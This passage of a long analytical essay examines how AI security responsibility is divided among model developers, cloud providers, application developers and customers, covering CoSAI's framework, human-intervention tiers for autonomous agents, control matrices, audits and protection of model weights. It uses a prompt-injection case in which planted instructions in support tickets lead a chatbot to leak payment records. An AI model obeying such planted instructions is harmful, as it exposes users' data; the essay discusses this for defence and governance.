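At autonomy levels 2 and 3, the application developer must build the approval steps or guardrails, and the agent platform must provide reliable ways to monitor the agent and enforce its limits. At levels 4 and 5, the application developer and the agent platform have what CoSAI calls "shared accountability". For level 5, CoSAI also advises customers to get contract clauses that cover the outcome of decisions across several domains.

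A good argument for moving accountability this way is that a user can't fairly answer for an action that nobody showed them. The argument against it is that the customer usually decides how much freedom an agent gets. A company that turned off the approval step to save time would move its agent up a level and shift some of the accountability to its suppliers. CoSAI limits this by keeping the customer accountable for the agent's boundaries, for escalation policies and for the means to intervene. The customer would still answer for a reckless decision to remove approvals, though the suppliers might have trouble proving that this decision caused the harm.

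The levels measure human involvement, which is a poor guide to danger. A level 4 agent that compiles scheduled reports may be harmless, while a chatbot that only looks up information can reveal personal data. Such a chatbot seems to belong at level 0, where CoSAI gives the user or the customer primary accountability for everything the agent does. That seems to conflict with the chatbot example, in which the application developer is responsible for the guardrails and access controls.

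This shift doesn't include the model developer, even though the model produces the agent's plans. If an agent went wrong because the model reasoned badly, the customer would have to rely on the model safety row in the earlier table.

#### Five tiers of intervention

The framework requires every autonomous agent to have a way for humans to intervene immediately. Application developers build it, while customers are accountable for the policy on using it and for training their staff. CoSAI gives an example with five tiers of intervention. In tier 1, software automatically steers the agent after a minor breach. In tier 2, operations staff have five minutes to redirect an agent that is approaching a boundary. In tier 3, senior operations staff pause the agent within a minute of a policy breach. In tier 4, an incident commander halts it within ten seconds of a safety violation. Tier 5 is an emergency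 shutdown by the head of security or another executive in response to an "existential risk", which CoSAI doesn't define.

Ten seconds is barely enough time for a person to read an alert, so a company following tier 4 would probably have to let software halt the agent and leave the incident commander to decide whether to restart it. Five minutes can be too long, because an agent working at machine speed could cross the boundary long before anyone redirected it. A small company may not have an incident commander on duty.

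CoSAI's tiers are escalating responses to trouble with a single agent. CoSAI asks companies with level 4 or 5 agents to test all five tiers, which wouldn't make sense if each agent had only one. Chuvala misreads the tiers by pairing each autonomy level with one tier, so that a level 1 agent gets tier 1, described as approval before each action, and a level 5 agent gets tier 5, described as an audit afterwards.

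#### The purchasing agent

The announcement describes an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers for a financial firm. The agent platform's provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, and the application developer is responsible for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to. The firm is accountable for the business rules and for deciding when a human must step in. CoSAI writes that before deploying the agent, the firm should settle who is responsible if the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept.

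In a sample prompt in the framework, CoSAI puts agents that negotiate with suppliers at autonomy level 4. Under the general rule for that level, the application developer and the agent platform would share accountability for the agent's behaviour. In the announcement, however, CoSAI calls those two parties only responsible and names the firm using the agents as the sole accountable party. If the firm accepted a bad contract, it could cite the framework to argue that others are accountable, while its suppliers could cite the announcement to argue that the firm alone is.

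### Whether the framework follows its own rule

CoSAI's main tables of duties follow the one-party rule, but its table of operating models is much less clear. For each layer and operating model, that table has one entry for the customer and one for the provider, twenty pairs in all. Eleven of the customer entries read "Shared". All twenty provider entries read "Provider-managed", even for a customer that runs its own model on rented machines.

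According to the legend, "Provider-managed" means the provider owns and operates the layer and the customer inherits its controls. "Customer-owned" means the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. Seven pairs have both labels, including all five layers under IaaS. Taken literally, this means the cloud provider owns and operates a model that the customer is fully accountable for, and the labels contradict each other on whether the provider supplies controls for it.

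CoSAI almost certainly didn't mean this. The appendix divides IaaS duties much more sensibly: the provider supplies computers, storage and networking, and the customer handles the operating system, guardrails and monitoring. This is closer to what cloud companies accept. The provider is generally not responsible under IaaS for security flaws in a model the customer chose to run, according to Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*. The twenty-pair table is probably a bad summary of the appendix, but it's in the main part of the framework, where a busy reader will look first.

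"Shared" is easier to explain, because the legend defines it as both parties having "defined, complementary obligations", which allows each obligation to have one accountable party. *CoSAI Wizards*, the tool on a lead author's site, uses "Shared" for parties that do or support the work and a different label for the accountable owner. The tool follows draft 0.7, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that at least one of the drafters didn't use "Shared" to mean joint accountability.

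The framework also has a table of evidence that lists two accountable parties for each of layers 2, 3 and 4. Layers 2 and 4 still fit the rule because the two parties have separate duties. In layer 4, the cloud provider is accountable for computing infrastructure and the model developer for model safety. Layer 2 is divided similarly between the customer and the model developer, which is accountable for content filtering. Layer 3 is inconsistent because the table of evidence lists the agent platform as accountable alongside the application developer, while the table of duties gives the platform only a supporting role.

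The rule that each duty belongs to one party also has an exception at autonomy levels 4 and 5, where agents act with the least supervision and accountability is shared.

CoSAI suggests that companies give the framework to a language model, with instructions to name exactly one accountable party for each component and never to leave accountability ambiguous. A model that follows these instructions will have to choose between conflicting entries. Two companies could give the same framework to different models and receive tables that disagree, with no indication of which assignments were guesses.

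### Dividing activities until one party remains

The best defence of the rule is that an activity that seems to have two accountable parties is really two activities. Chuvala makes this argument about applications that run on one company's servers and send requests to a model on another's. If Cloudflare hosts the application and Anthropic hosts Claude, for example, running the platform is two separate jobs. Cloudflare is accountable for keeping the application online, and Anthropic is accountable for keeping the model available. AWS treats "shared" controls such as patching the same way.

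Assigning each duty to one party works well when each company controls its own part and someone can check the parts separately. It can also fill the gap for retrieved documents under PaaS. The customer could be responsible for choosing which documents go into the collection, the cloud provider for keeping other customers out of it, and the application developer for checking each user's permissions before retrieval. Someone would also have to check the documents for hidden instructions. No party is the obvious choice for that task, but listing the duties this way at least lets the parties see that they need to assign it.

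Assigning each duty to one party works less well when the result depends on several parts together. Suppose a model developer promises that its model will resist 99 of every 100 injection attempts, and an application developer promises that its filter will catch nine of every ten that remain. If both keep their promises and the two defences fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. About ten of every 10,000 attempts would then leak data, even though every duty had one accountable party that fulfilled it. The real number could be much higher, because attackers repeat whatever works.

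The companies could add another activity, such as keeping the total number of leaks below some limit, and make the application developer accountable for it. This satisfies the rule and may be the best available answer, since the application developer can at least choose the model and restrict its access to data. But the application developer can't retrain the model. As Chuvala points out, a model's behaviour can change between minor releases, so an application developer might miss its target because of somebody else's change. Chuvala recommends a contract clause requiring notice of such changes.

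Shared accountability for highly autonomous agents raises the same difficulty. The agent platform's software controls how the agent coordinates its steps, and the application developer sets the limits within which it works. If an agent takes twenty steps that are each permitted but together cause harm, it may be impossible to tell whose part failed. CoSAI may have written "shared accountability" here because it couldn't find a clear way to divide responsibility either.

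Dividing duties more finely also creates more boundaries between companies, and CoSAI itself warns that handoffs fail when nobody can see the whole system. The rule of one party per duty is most useful during negotiations, as a way to find duties that are still assigned to two parties and need more discussion. It is less convincing as a description of what the framework has achieved, because anyone can defend a shared duty by saying that the parties haven't divided it finely enough yet.

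### The same chatbot under other schemes

AWS's scoping matrix for generative AI has five scopes, arranged by how much of the model and its data the customer owns, from using a public chatbot (scope 1) to training a model from scratch (scope 5). The leaking chatbot belongs in scope 3, which covers applications built on somebody else's model. AWS's example for scope 3, a customer support chatbot that uses company data and reaches Claude through Bedrock, is almost identical to Lyft's.

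Under the matrix, the customer should consider how attackers might use prompt injection against the chatbot, filter data before it reaches the model, and read the legal terms of both the cloud service and the model developer. The matrix lists no duties for AWS or Anthropic, so it's useful for planning the customer's work but can't settle a dispute between the three companies.

AWS's *Prompt injection security* is more direct, stating that on Bedrock, preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. The database supplier secures the database, and the application developer has to stop the commands from reaching it.

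The comparison to SQL injection is only partly fair. Programmers can prevent most SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database doesn't run data as commands. A language model receives its instructions and the user's text together, and no equivalent separation is fully reliable. A database that runs a malicious command is also working as designed, whereas a model that follows a stranger's instructions over its operator's is doing something its developer tried to train it not to do. CoSAI's division reflects this difference better because it holds the model developer responsible for the weakness. AWS, which also develops models, leaves the model developer out of its version.

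Google's Secure AI Framework has two roles, model creators and model consumers. Its *Controls* lists 24 safeguards and states who "can implement" each one. Creators alone handle three, all concerning training data, and consumers alone handle six, including limits on what an agent may do. The other fifteen can fall to both, although four of these apply to a consumer only if it stores models. The fifteen include checks on a model's input and output, the safeguards most directly aimed at the chatbot attack. Lyft and Anthropic could each conclude from the list that the other would do the checking.

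The framework also has no separate role for a cloud provider. On Bedrock, AWS stores and runs Claude but created neither the model nor the application, so it's unclear whether AWS counts as a creator, a consumer that stores models, or neither. Google Cloud separately publishes a division of responsibilities for its own AI platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, while customers secure their applications, manage access and watch for incidents. Under that division too, the customer would be mostly responsible if a chatbot leaked data through its own database connection.

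The Cloud Security Alliance's 2023 proposal, *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), also divided the work between two parties, an AI service provider and an AI service user, which builds the application. The chatbot would count as PaaS. The provider would secure the model and its training data and might supply some guardrails, while the user would handle the remaining prompt controls and all of the application's security. This division is reasonable for 2023, but it treats the cloud provider and the model developer as one company, so it can't be used to decide whether AWS or Anthropic should fix a weakness in Claude.

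Manral also left application security and much of the prompt filtering with the service user under SaaS. CoSAI gives most of that work to the vendor, which seems more realistic because the buyer of a finished application often can't change its filters. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) came out on 22 June, less than four weeks after CoSAI approved its framework. It addresses who is responsible for what as companies move agents from prototypes into production, and companies that want a single answer now have to reconcile it with CoSAI's framework.

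### Whether AWS had published a model for AI

CoSAI is right, in a narrow sense, that AWS had no AI shared responsibility model when CoSAI's framework came out. AWS's general shared responsibility page does not divide responsibilities separately for AI. AWS's scoping matrices and AI Security Framework sort projects and controls but do not assign duties to each company in the chain.

But AWS does apply its general model to Bedrock. It makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection and, according to AWS's *Data protection*, leaves them in control of their own content. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the service itself and customers respond to those on their own side. These pages are undated, so some may be newer than CoSAI's framework. Together they divide responsibility for AI, but only between two parties, and a customer has to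 assemble the division from the documentation.

AWS has a clear position on prompt injection, which is less favourable to the customer than CoSAI's. A customer who took CoSAI's remark at face value might instead assume that AWS had no position and was open to negotiation.

### What happens when the accountable party fails

CoSAI sets no penalty for failing to meet a duty. The framework identifies who is accountable and what evidence would show it. It leaves liability, enforcement and repairs to contracts, regulation and each company's own policies, and advises companies to make sure their contracts cover consequences at each boundary between layers.

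This is a reasonable limit, since the contributors would probably have struggled to agree on who pays, but it weakens the word "accountable". In the chatbot example, Anthropic would answer for Claude's susceptibility to prompt injection, but the framework doesn't specify whether that means paying Lyft, retraining the model or updating the model card. A large customer can negotiate over this, while a small one that buys access on standard terms may have to accept them as written.

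People outside the chain of companies can't rely on the framework. In the Canadian airline case, according to CoSAI, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity and lost. Even a perfect table of duties wouldn't have changed what the airline owed the passenger. At most, it could have helped the airline recover the money from a supplier, if their contract allowed that.

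## Turning assigned duties into controls and evidence

A company can be accountable for a duty without having carried it out. Under CoSAI's division, Anthropic is responsible for how easily an attacker's message can mislead Claude, but Lyft still has to find out what Anthropic has done about it. Buyers usually break a duty like this into controls and ask for evidence of each one. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a catalogue of such controls, the AI Controls Matrix, and runs a public registry where companies can report how they meet it.

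### The AI Controls Matrix

Version 1.1 of the matrix has 247 controls in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) by Bregkou, an analyst at the alliance. Seventeen of the domains, such as logging and incident management, come from the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. Only Model Security is new, although some older domains have gained controls for AI.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a spreadsheet that records each control's type, owner, place in the model's life cycle and related threats. Three of its five roles correspond to the model developer, the application developer and the customer. The other two divide the cloud provider's work between a "cloud service provider", which supplies the infrastructure, and an "orchestrated service provider", which runs the platform connecting models to a company's systems. AWS seems to hold both provider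 roles for Lyft's assistant, because Bedrock is a platform on Amazon's own machines.

A questionnaire of 320 yes-or-no questions accompanies the controls. A supplier can answer it and publish the results, or a buyer can send it to a supplier before signing a contract. The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes separate guides for each role on how to implement and audit the controls. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, auditors also check the buyer, confirming that its contracts state its audit requirements for vendors and that its policy sets out the cloud provider's responsibilities.

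Eleven of the thirteen Model Security controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) include tasks shared by at least two parties.

| Role | Model Security controls with tasks for this role (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Model developer | 12 |
| Application developer | 10 |
| Platform operator ("orchestrated service provider") | 6 |
| Cloud infrastructure provider | 3 |
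| Customer | 2 |

These counts come from the guide for model developers, so the guides for other roles may add tasks. The counts also cover only one domain, and the cloud provider will have much more to do in areas such as data centre security.

Sharing a control can make sense. For example, all four kinds of provider must verify a model's cryptographic signature when they receive it, because each needs to know that nobody has tampered with its copy. The alliance makes only the developer responsible for hardening a model against attacks, since this requires access to the weights.

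Bregkou lists the protection of model weights among the purposes of the Model Security domain, but none of the domain's thirteen controls directly requires anyone to keep stored weights secret. The closest ones detect changes to a model file, so they wouldn't detect someone copying it. The matrix's general controls on encryption and access presumably cover theft, but a buyer who checked only the Model Security answers could overlook it.

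### Prompt injection under the matrix

The control most specific to prompt injection is AIS-15, which the alliance calls prompt differentiation. It requires mechanisms that let the model distinguish a user's instructions from data and from system instructions. A company might place fixed markers around each kind of text, or label every retrieved document as data. If a support ticket then contained an instruction to reveal payment records, the model would be more likely to treat it as data and not follow it.

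AIS-15 applies to all four kinds of provider but normally not to the customer. Two neighbouring controls, on filtering inputs and outputs, assign responsibility in the same way. The table below combines these three controls with others relevant to the attack.

| Role | Company in Lyft's case | Main work against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Separate instructions from data, filter inputs and outputs, test the model with known attacks and train it to resist them |
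| Platform operator | AWS | Separate instructions from data, filter inputs and outputs |
| Cloud infrastructure provider | AWS | The same as the platform operator |
| Application developer | Lyft | Separate instructions from data, filter inputs and outputs, rank known weaknesses and fix the worst first |
| Customer | Lyft | Log inputs and outputs, plan for incidents |

All five roles share the customer's duties of logging and planning for incidents. They also share a control on setting security boundaries for agents, which involves limiting each agent's access based on its role and the data's sensitivity. That control would probably matter most for Lyft's assistant.

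The matrix is a useful list of work, but a poor way to decide who is accountable for the result. AIS-15, for example, applies even to a company that only rents out computing power, which may never see its customers' prompts, let alone format them. CoSAI's division of responsibility for the chatbot attack is better for deciding accountability. A buyer could take the controls from the matrix and the accountable parties from CoSAI, and write both into the contract.

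Under AIS-15, the Cloud Security Alliance gives the four providers the same six tasks, all concerning policies and procedures. They must define the policy's scope, decide who approves it, document the formats, review everything at least once a year, train staff and set requirements for testing. An auditor could confirm most of this from paperwork without learning how often attacks succeed. The testing requirements include trying hostile inputs, so a buyer should ask for those results.

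### How to read the mappings

Companies usually follow more than one framework, so the alliance compares the matrix with five others. For each one, it judges whether each of the matrix's 247 controls has a full counterpart ("no gap"), a partial one, or none ("full gap").

| Framework | Full counterpart | Partial counterpart | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
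| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk frameworks | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The comparison checks the matrix's controls against ISO/IEC 42001, so it shows what the matrix adds. A company that already meets ISO/IEC 42001 has full counterparts for 145 of the controls and some work left on the other 102. The comparison doesn't show how much of ISO/IEC 42001 a company would meet by following the matrix.

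The difference matters most for the EU AI Act. Suppose one law had 60 requirements and another had 600, and each law fully matched the same 50 controls. Both would have the same figures in the table, although following the matrix might satisfy most of the first law and very little of the second. A company could implement all 247 controls and still break the law, so to check whether it complies, it has to start from the law's requirements and look for a control that meets each one.

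Bregkou sometimes blurs this distinction, for instance by citing the 59% of controls with full counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 when describing the matrix as an "implementation bridge" for that standard. The percentage isn't evidence that the matrix is a good bridge, though it may well be one, because the standard sets high-level objectives and the matrix gives more detailed instructions.

The low figures also partly reflect differences in scope, which makes them less alarming. The EU AI Act and the NIST frameworks don't prescribe controls for data centres or encryption keys, so many of the matrix's controls have no counterpart in them. AIUC-1 similarly leaves general IT security to other standards, which accounts for 97 of its 104 gaps. The counts are more useful than Bregkou's ratings, which treat such gaps inconsistently. Bregkou cites AIUC-1's reliance on other standards to justify rating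 its alignment "high", but gives the NIST frameworks the lowest rating even though they also leave infrastructure to a companion document.

### Self-assessments and audits

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records a company uses to run its AI work. An outside certifier audits the system and later returns for surveillance audits. In November 2024, AWS announced a certificate covering Bedrock and three other services, and a year later it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings.

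Such a certificate can remain valid when a product's models change. Microsoft 365 Copilot relied mainly on OpenAI's technology when it was first certified in 2025, and has since added Anthropic's Claude, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. The auditors again found no issues. This is reasonable, since a good management system should handle a new supplier, but it means the certificate isn't evidence of how any particular model behaves.

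The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched its own assurance programme, STAR for AI, in October 2025. At Level 1, a company answers the matrix's questionnaire about itself and publishes the answers in the alliance's registry. It can also earn a badge by submitting them to an automated check called Valid-AI-ted. The check can assess whether an answer looks complete and convincing, but it can't inspect the company's servers.

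Level 2 involves an outside auditor, and what the auditor examines depends on the route. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes routes that build on ISO/IEC 42001, the general information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or SOC 2, a type of report on an independent accountant's examination of a provider's controls.

Microsoft's entry shows why the route to Level 2 matters. It combines an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a questionnaire that passed the automated check. Microsoft had the certificate by 24 October 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365*, and the questionnaire is dated 18 November. On 20 November, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) announced that Microsoft had reached Level 2. An outside auditor had examined how Microsoft manages AI, but apparently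 only software had assessed its answers on the matrix's individual controls. The alliance now describes the extra controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed", so a buyer should ask who assessed them.

#### The older certificate that Bedrock holds

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* describe Bedrock as "STAR Level 2 certified". This refers to the alliance's older STAR programme for cloud services, which uses the Cloud Controls Matrix, a framework with no Model Security domain. A buyer could easily mistake this certification for STAR for AI Level 2, because the names are nearly identical and Bedrock is an AI product.

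The cloud certificate is still good evidence for the duties it covers. Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Certification* says that an accredited auditor scores how maturely the company manages each domain of the cloud matrix. That is closer human checking of the alliance's controls than Microsoft's Level 2 entry for AI seems to involve. The certificate would help Lyft judge whether AWS protects its data centres and manages access to its systems, but not whether Claude resists prompt injection.

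### Which companies have filed

Anthropic, OpenAI and the three large cloud providers all appear in the registry, but of these only Microsoft has a STAR for AI entry, which covers Microsoft 365, including Copilot. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Microsoft* shows only the older cloud documents for Azure, where customers build their own AI applications.

| Company or service | STAR for AI | Older cloud STAR | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
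|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, including Copilot | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 1 | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | None | Levels 1 and 2 | Yes, for its AI model service |
| AWS | None | Levels 1 and 2 | Yes, including Bedrock |
| Google Cloud | None | Levels 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | None | Yes |
| OpenAI | None | Level 1 | None in the registry |

The ISO/IEC 42001 column also draws on the companies' own announcements, including Microsoft's for Azure AI Foundry Models and Google Cloud's, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024). The AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft 365 listings date from about August or September 2026, so any of these companies may have filed since.

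Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) named Anthropic, Microsoft, and the customer service software firms Sierra and Zendesk among the companies that had "already submitted to the registry". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* show only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with no answers to the matrix's questionnaire, where a buyer would find details of specific controls. OpenAI has published answers, but the alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* show that it used the older cloud questionnaire.

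AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic already have the certificate that made up half of Microsoft's Level 2 entry, but they haven't published the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Google* shows that Google has completed the cloud version, and AWS has too, so both know the process. Perhaps they prefer to answer such questions privately, or few customers have asked for public answers. Until the answers are public, Lyft would have to send the 320 questions to AWS and Anthropic itself, and a small company that did the same might not get a reply.

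Buyers should also check the dates and versions of registry entries. Microsoft 365's answers use version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, which predates the current matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Amazon Web Services (AWS)* dates AWS's cloud self-assessment to 11 March 2027, a future date. The same entry lists that date as six months ago, so the alliance probably meant 2026.

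### The evidence CoSAI asks vendors for

CoSAI's responsibility framework includes an appendix on the minimum evidence a buyer should get from each type of vendor.

| Vendor | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Model cards, training data documents, bias evaluations, red-team results, list of software components |
| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of penetration tests, commitments on incident response |
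| Agent platform | Documents on agent behaviour and on how humans can override it, SOC 2 Type II report |
| Vendor of finished AI applications | Whatever applies from the other three rows |

A Type II report covers how controls worked over a period of months, while a Type I report covers only their design at one date. Red-team results come from testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

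CoSAI calls this list an example. It includes bias evaluations, although CoSAI's scope excludes bias. It also has no row for a contractor that builds a custom application, even though in CoSAI's chatbot example application developers are accountable for guardrails and access controls. In a separate table arranged by layer, CoSAI asks for architecture documents and safety tests at the application layer, so a buyer who hires a contractor should use that table too.

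The model developer's documents are the most relevant to prompt injection, but they are usually the developer's own account of its model. Even an honest model card may omit a weakness that the developer never looked for. Outside red-teamers would be more independent, though their results apply only to the version they tested.

| Document | Who checks the claims | What it can show | What it can't show |
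|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Nobody, or software for the badge | Which controls the company says it has | Whether the answers are true |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Outside certifier | The company has a system for managing AI | How well a particular model resists attack |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Outside auditor, sometimes with software | More than Level 1, depending on the route | That every control works |
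| Cloud STAR Level 2 | Outside auditor | How well the company manages cloud security | Anything specific to the model |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Independent accountant | The controls in scope worked over a past period | Whether controls outside the scope work |
| Model card | Usually nobody outside the developer | Intended uses, test results and disclosed weaknesses | Weaknesses the developer missed or left out |
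| Red-team report | The testers | Which attacks worked on the tested version | That other attacks will fail |

For the assistant that might leak payment histories, Lyft would need several of these. A SOC 2 report or the cloud STAR certificate would be good evidence that AWS keeps its customers' systems apart. The best evidence from Anthropic would be red-team results for the version of Claude that Lyft uses. Neither supplier's documents can show whether Lyft connected the assistant to the right records with the right permissions. Lyft could check this with a simple test, logging in as one driver and trying to get another driver's history.

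### Evidence for agents

AIUC-1 certifies the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It is meant to complement ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, so a buyer with only an AIUC-1 certificate would learn little about the vendor's offices, staff or backups. But it covers most of the matrix's AI-specific subjects, including application security, data protection and identity.

Of the 104 controls in the matrix that have no counterpart in AIUC-1, Bregkou counts seven as real differences on AI. These include AIS-15, which covers separating instructions from data, as well as controls on testing a company's response to AI incidents and storing models in file formats that can't carry hidden code. The comparison used the version of AIUC-1 from the second quarter of 2026, and later versions may have closed some of the gaps. AIUC-1 may still cover prompt injection without a counterpart to AIS-15, since a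 certifier can test whether attacks succeed without requiring a particular defence.

The alliance is also extending its programme to more autonomous systems. In April 2026 its new nonprofit, the CSAI Foundation, announced a catastrophic risk annex to STAR for AI to cover failures that the matrix doesn't yet fully address, according to Security Boulevard.

CoSAI calls for more evidence as an agent's autonomy level rises. At levels 0 and 1, where humans start every action, a company needs ordinary application logs and a record of which tools the agent may use. At levels 2 and 3, it must also show that approvals or guardrails work, and test every quarter that a human can override the agent. At levels 4 and 5, it must test the emergency shutdown monthly or after each deployment, review the agent's permissions regularly, and keep full logs of the agent's actions, including messages to other agents.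 CoSAI adds quarterly red-teaming for level 5.

Much of this evidence is stronger than a certificate because it comes from testing the safeguard on the actual agent. A successful shutdown test from last month shows that the shutdown worked then, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows at most that the company has a process for arranging such tests.

A system's level of autonomy is a poor guide to both its danger and the evidence a buyer needs. CoSAI asks for the least evidence at levels 0 and 1, but the buyer of a simple chatbot that can reach personal data should still ask for tests of its access controls.

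## Protecting model weights on a cloud provider's machines

A developer usually can't keep its model weights secret alone, because copies are stored in data centres that other companies own. Lyft's support assistant, for example, runs Claude on AWS's machines. Google and Microsoft also host Claude, and all three companies train models that compete with it. Anthropic therefore depends on competitors to protect its weights from theft, including any theft by their own employees.

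Theft of a model's weights could endanger the public as well as hurt the developer's business. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief could run the stolen model on outside machines, without the developer's monitoring and filters. Someone trying to build a biological weapon could then question the model for weeks without anyone noticing.

CoSAI's framework doesn't clearly assign responsibility for protecting model weights on a cloud provider's machines. It makes the developer responsible for the model's security and the cloud provider responsible for the computing infrastructure, but a copy of Claude on an AWS server involves both.

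### How Amazon Bedrock holds a model

AWS keeps Bedrock's models in what it calls Model Deployment Accounts, with one account per developer in every AWS region that offers Bedrock. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into them, and from then on the developer has no access.

This arrangement is good for customers because it also keeps the developer from accessing their prompts. But it complicates Anthropic's promise to protect the weights. Anthropic can't access the account that holds them, so it can't check for itself who has logged in or whether AWS has set the account up correctly.

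Bedrock is one of several places that hold Claude. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was available through Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and its own service. A version for national security work runs in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance.

The same report describes ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect weights. For example, a second employee must approve any request for access, staff computers run only approved software, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were ten megabytes a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than two days, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing.

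Most of these controls stop attackers who come in through Anthropic's own staff, computers or network, and Anthropic can't install them in an account it can't enter. It instead requires its hosts to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor login, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests, approval for access to models, and protections against insider threats. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic's list isn't evidence that the hosts meet them.

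### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, gave the industry a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

| RAND level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
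| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Anthropic protects its strongest models at level 3 (ASL-3) of its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. Under ASL-3, it aims to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state hackers who aren't specifically targeting it. ASL-3 is close to level 3 on RAND's separate scale, but probably falls a little short because RAND level 3 includes insider threats and Anthropic doesn't aim to stop "sophisticated" insiders.

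No large developer seems to have reached level 4. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet defend against sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences, and it benefits from making its own shortfall look normal. Still, companies rarely volunteer that a government could steal their main product, which makes Anthropic's account of its own weakness more believable. Developers keep the details of their defences secret, so it is hard to compare them more precisely.

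In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic recommends stronger security for the future, "roughly in line with" RAND level 4. This would apply to models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

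Even level 4 may be too low. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI developers must do to succeed at safety, argued that level 4 would stop a state's routine attacks but not its top-priority ones. A model that greatly accelerated AI research would be an obvious priority for a foreign intelligence service.

A developer that stores its weights with several hosts is only as secure as the weakest host. Anthropic could reach level 4 in its own offices and still be at level 3 overall because of one badly run data centre. Security is also harder to judge because a developer has to decide whether to treat the hosts' employees as outsiders or insiders.

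### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum. He received replies from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who worked on the policy.

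In version 2.2 of the policy, which was in force at the time, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers. Habryka reasoned that this must include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since companies with competing models have more use for Claude's weights than almost anyone else.

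Claude was available in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, which suggested to Habryka that its weights were in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at either company ordered an espionage team to take the weights, Habryka argued, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The company would also control the cameras and entry logs that might reveal the theft. Habryka thought a competent team could then get the weights without much difficulty.

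Habryka published this on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. He suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, which would expose Claude to a wider range of attackers, but he cited only their general reputation and said he wasn't confident. He complained that the policy promised more than Anthropic was doing, though he didn't think the company was being particularly reckless.

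Clinton replied that ASL-3 protections apply wherever Anthropic deploys its models, including on clouds, and that Anthropic had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that cloud providers couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a policy change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

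That answer is much weaker than the original assurance. Using the same protections everywhere doesn't help against an attacker they don't cover. Karnofsky also cited the May change and said Habryka's scenario was out of scope.

#### What counts as an insider

Before version 2.2, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. But Anthropic didn't define "insider", so people could read the exclusion in at least three ways.

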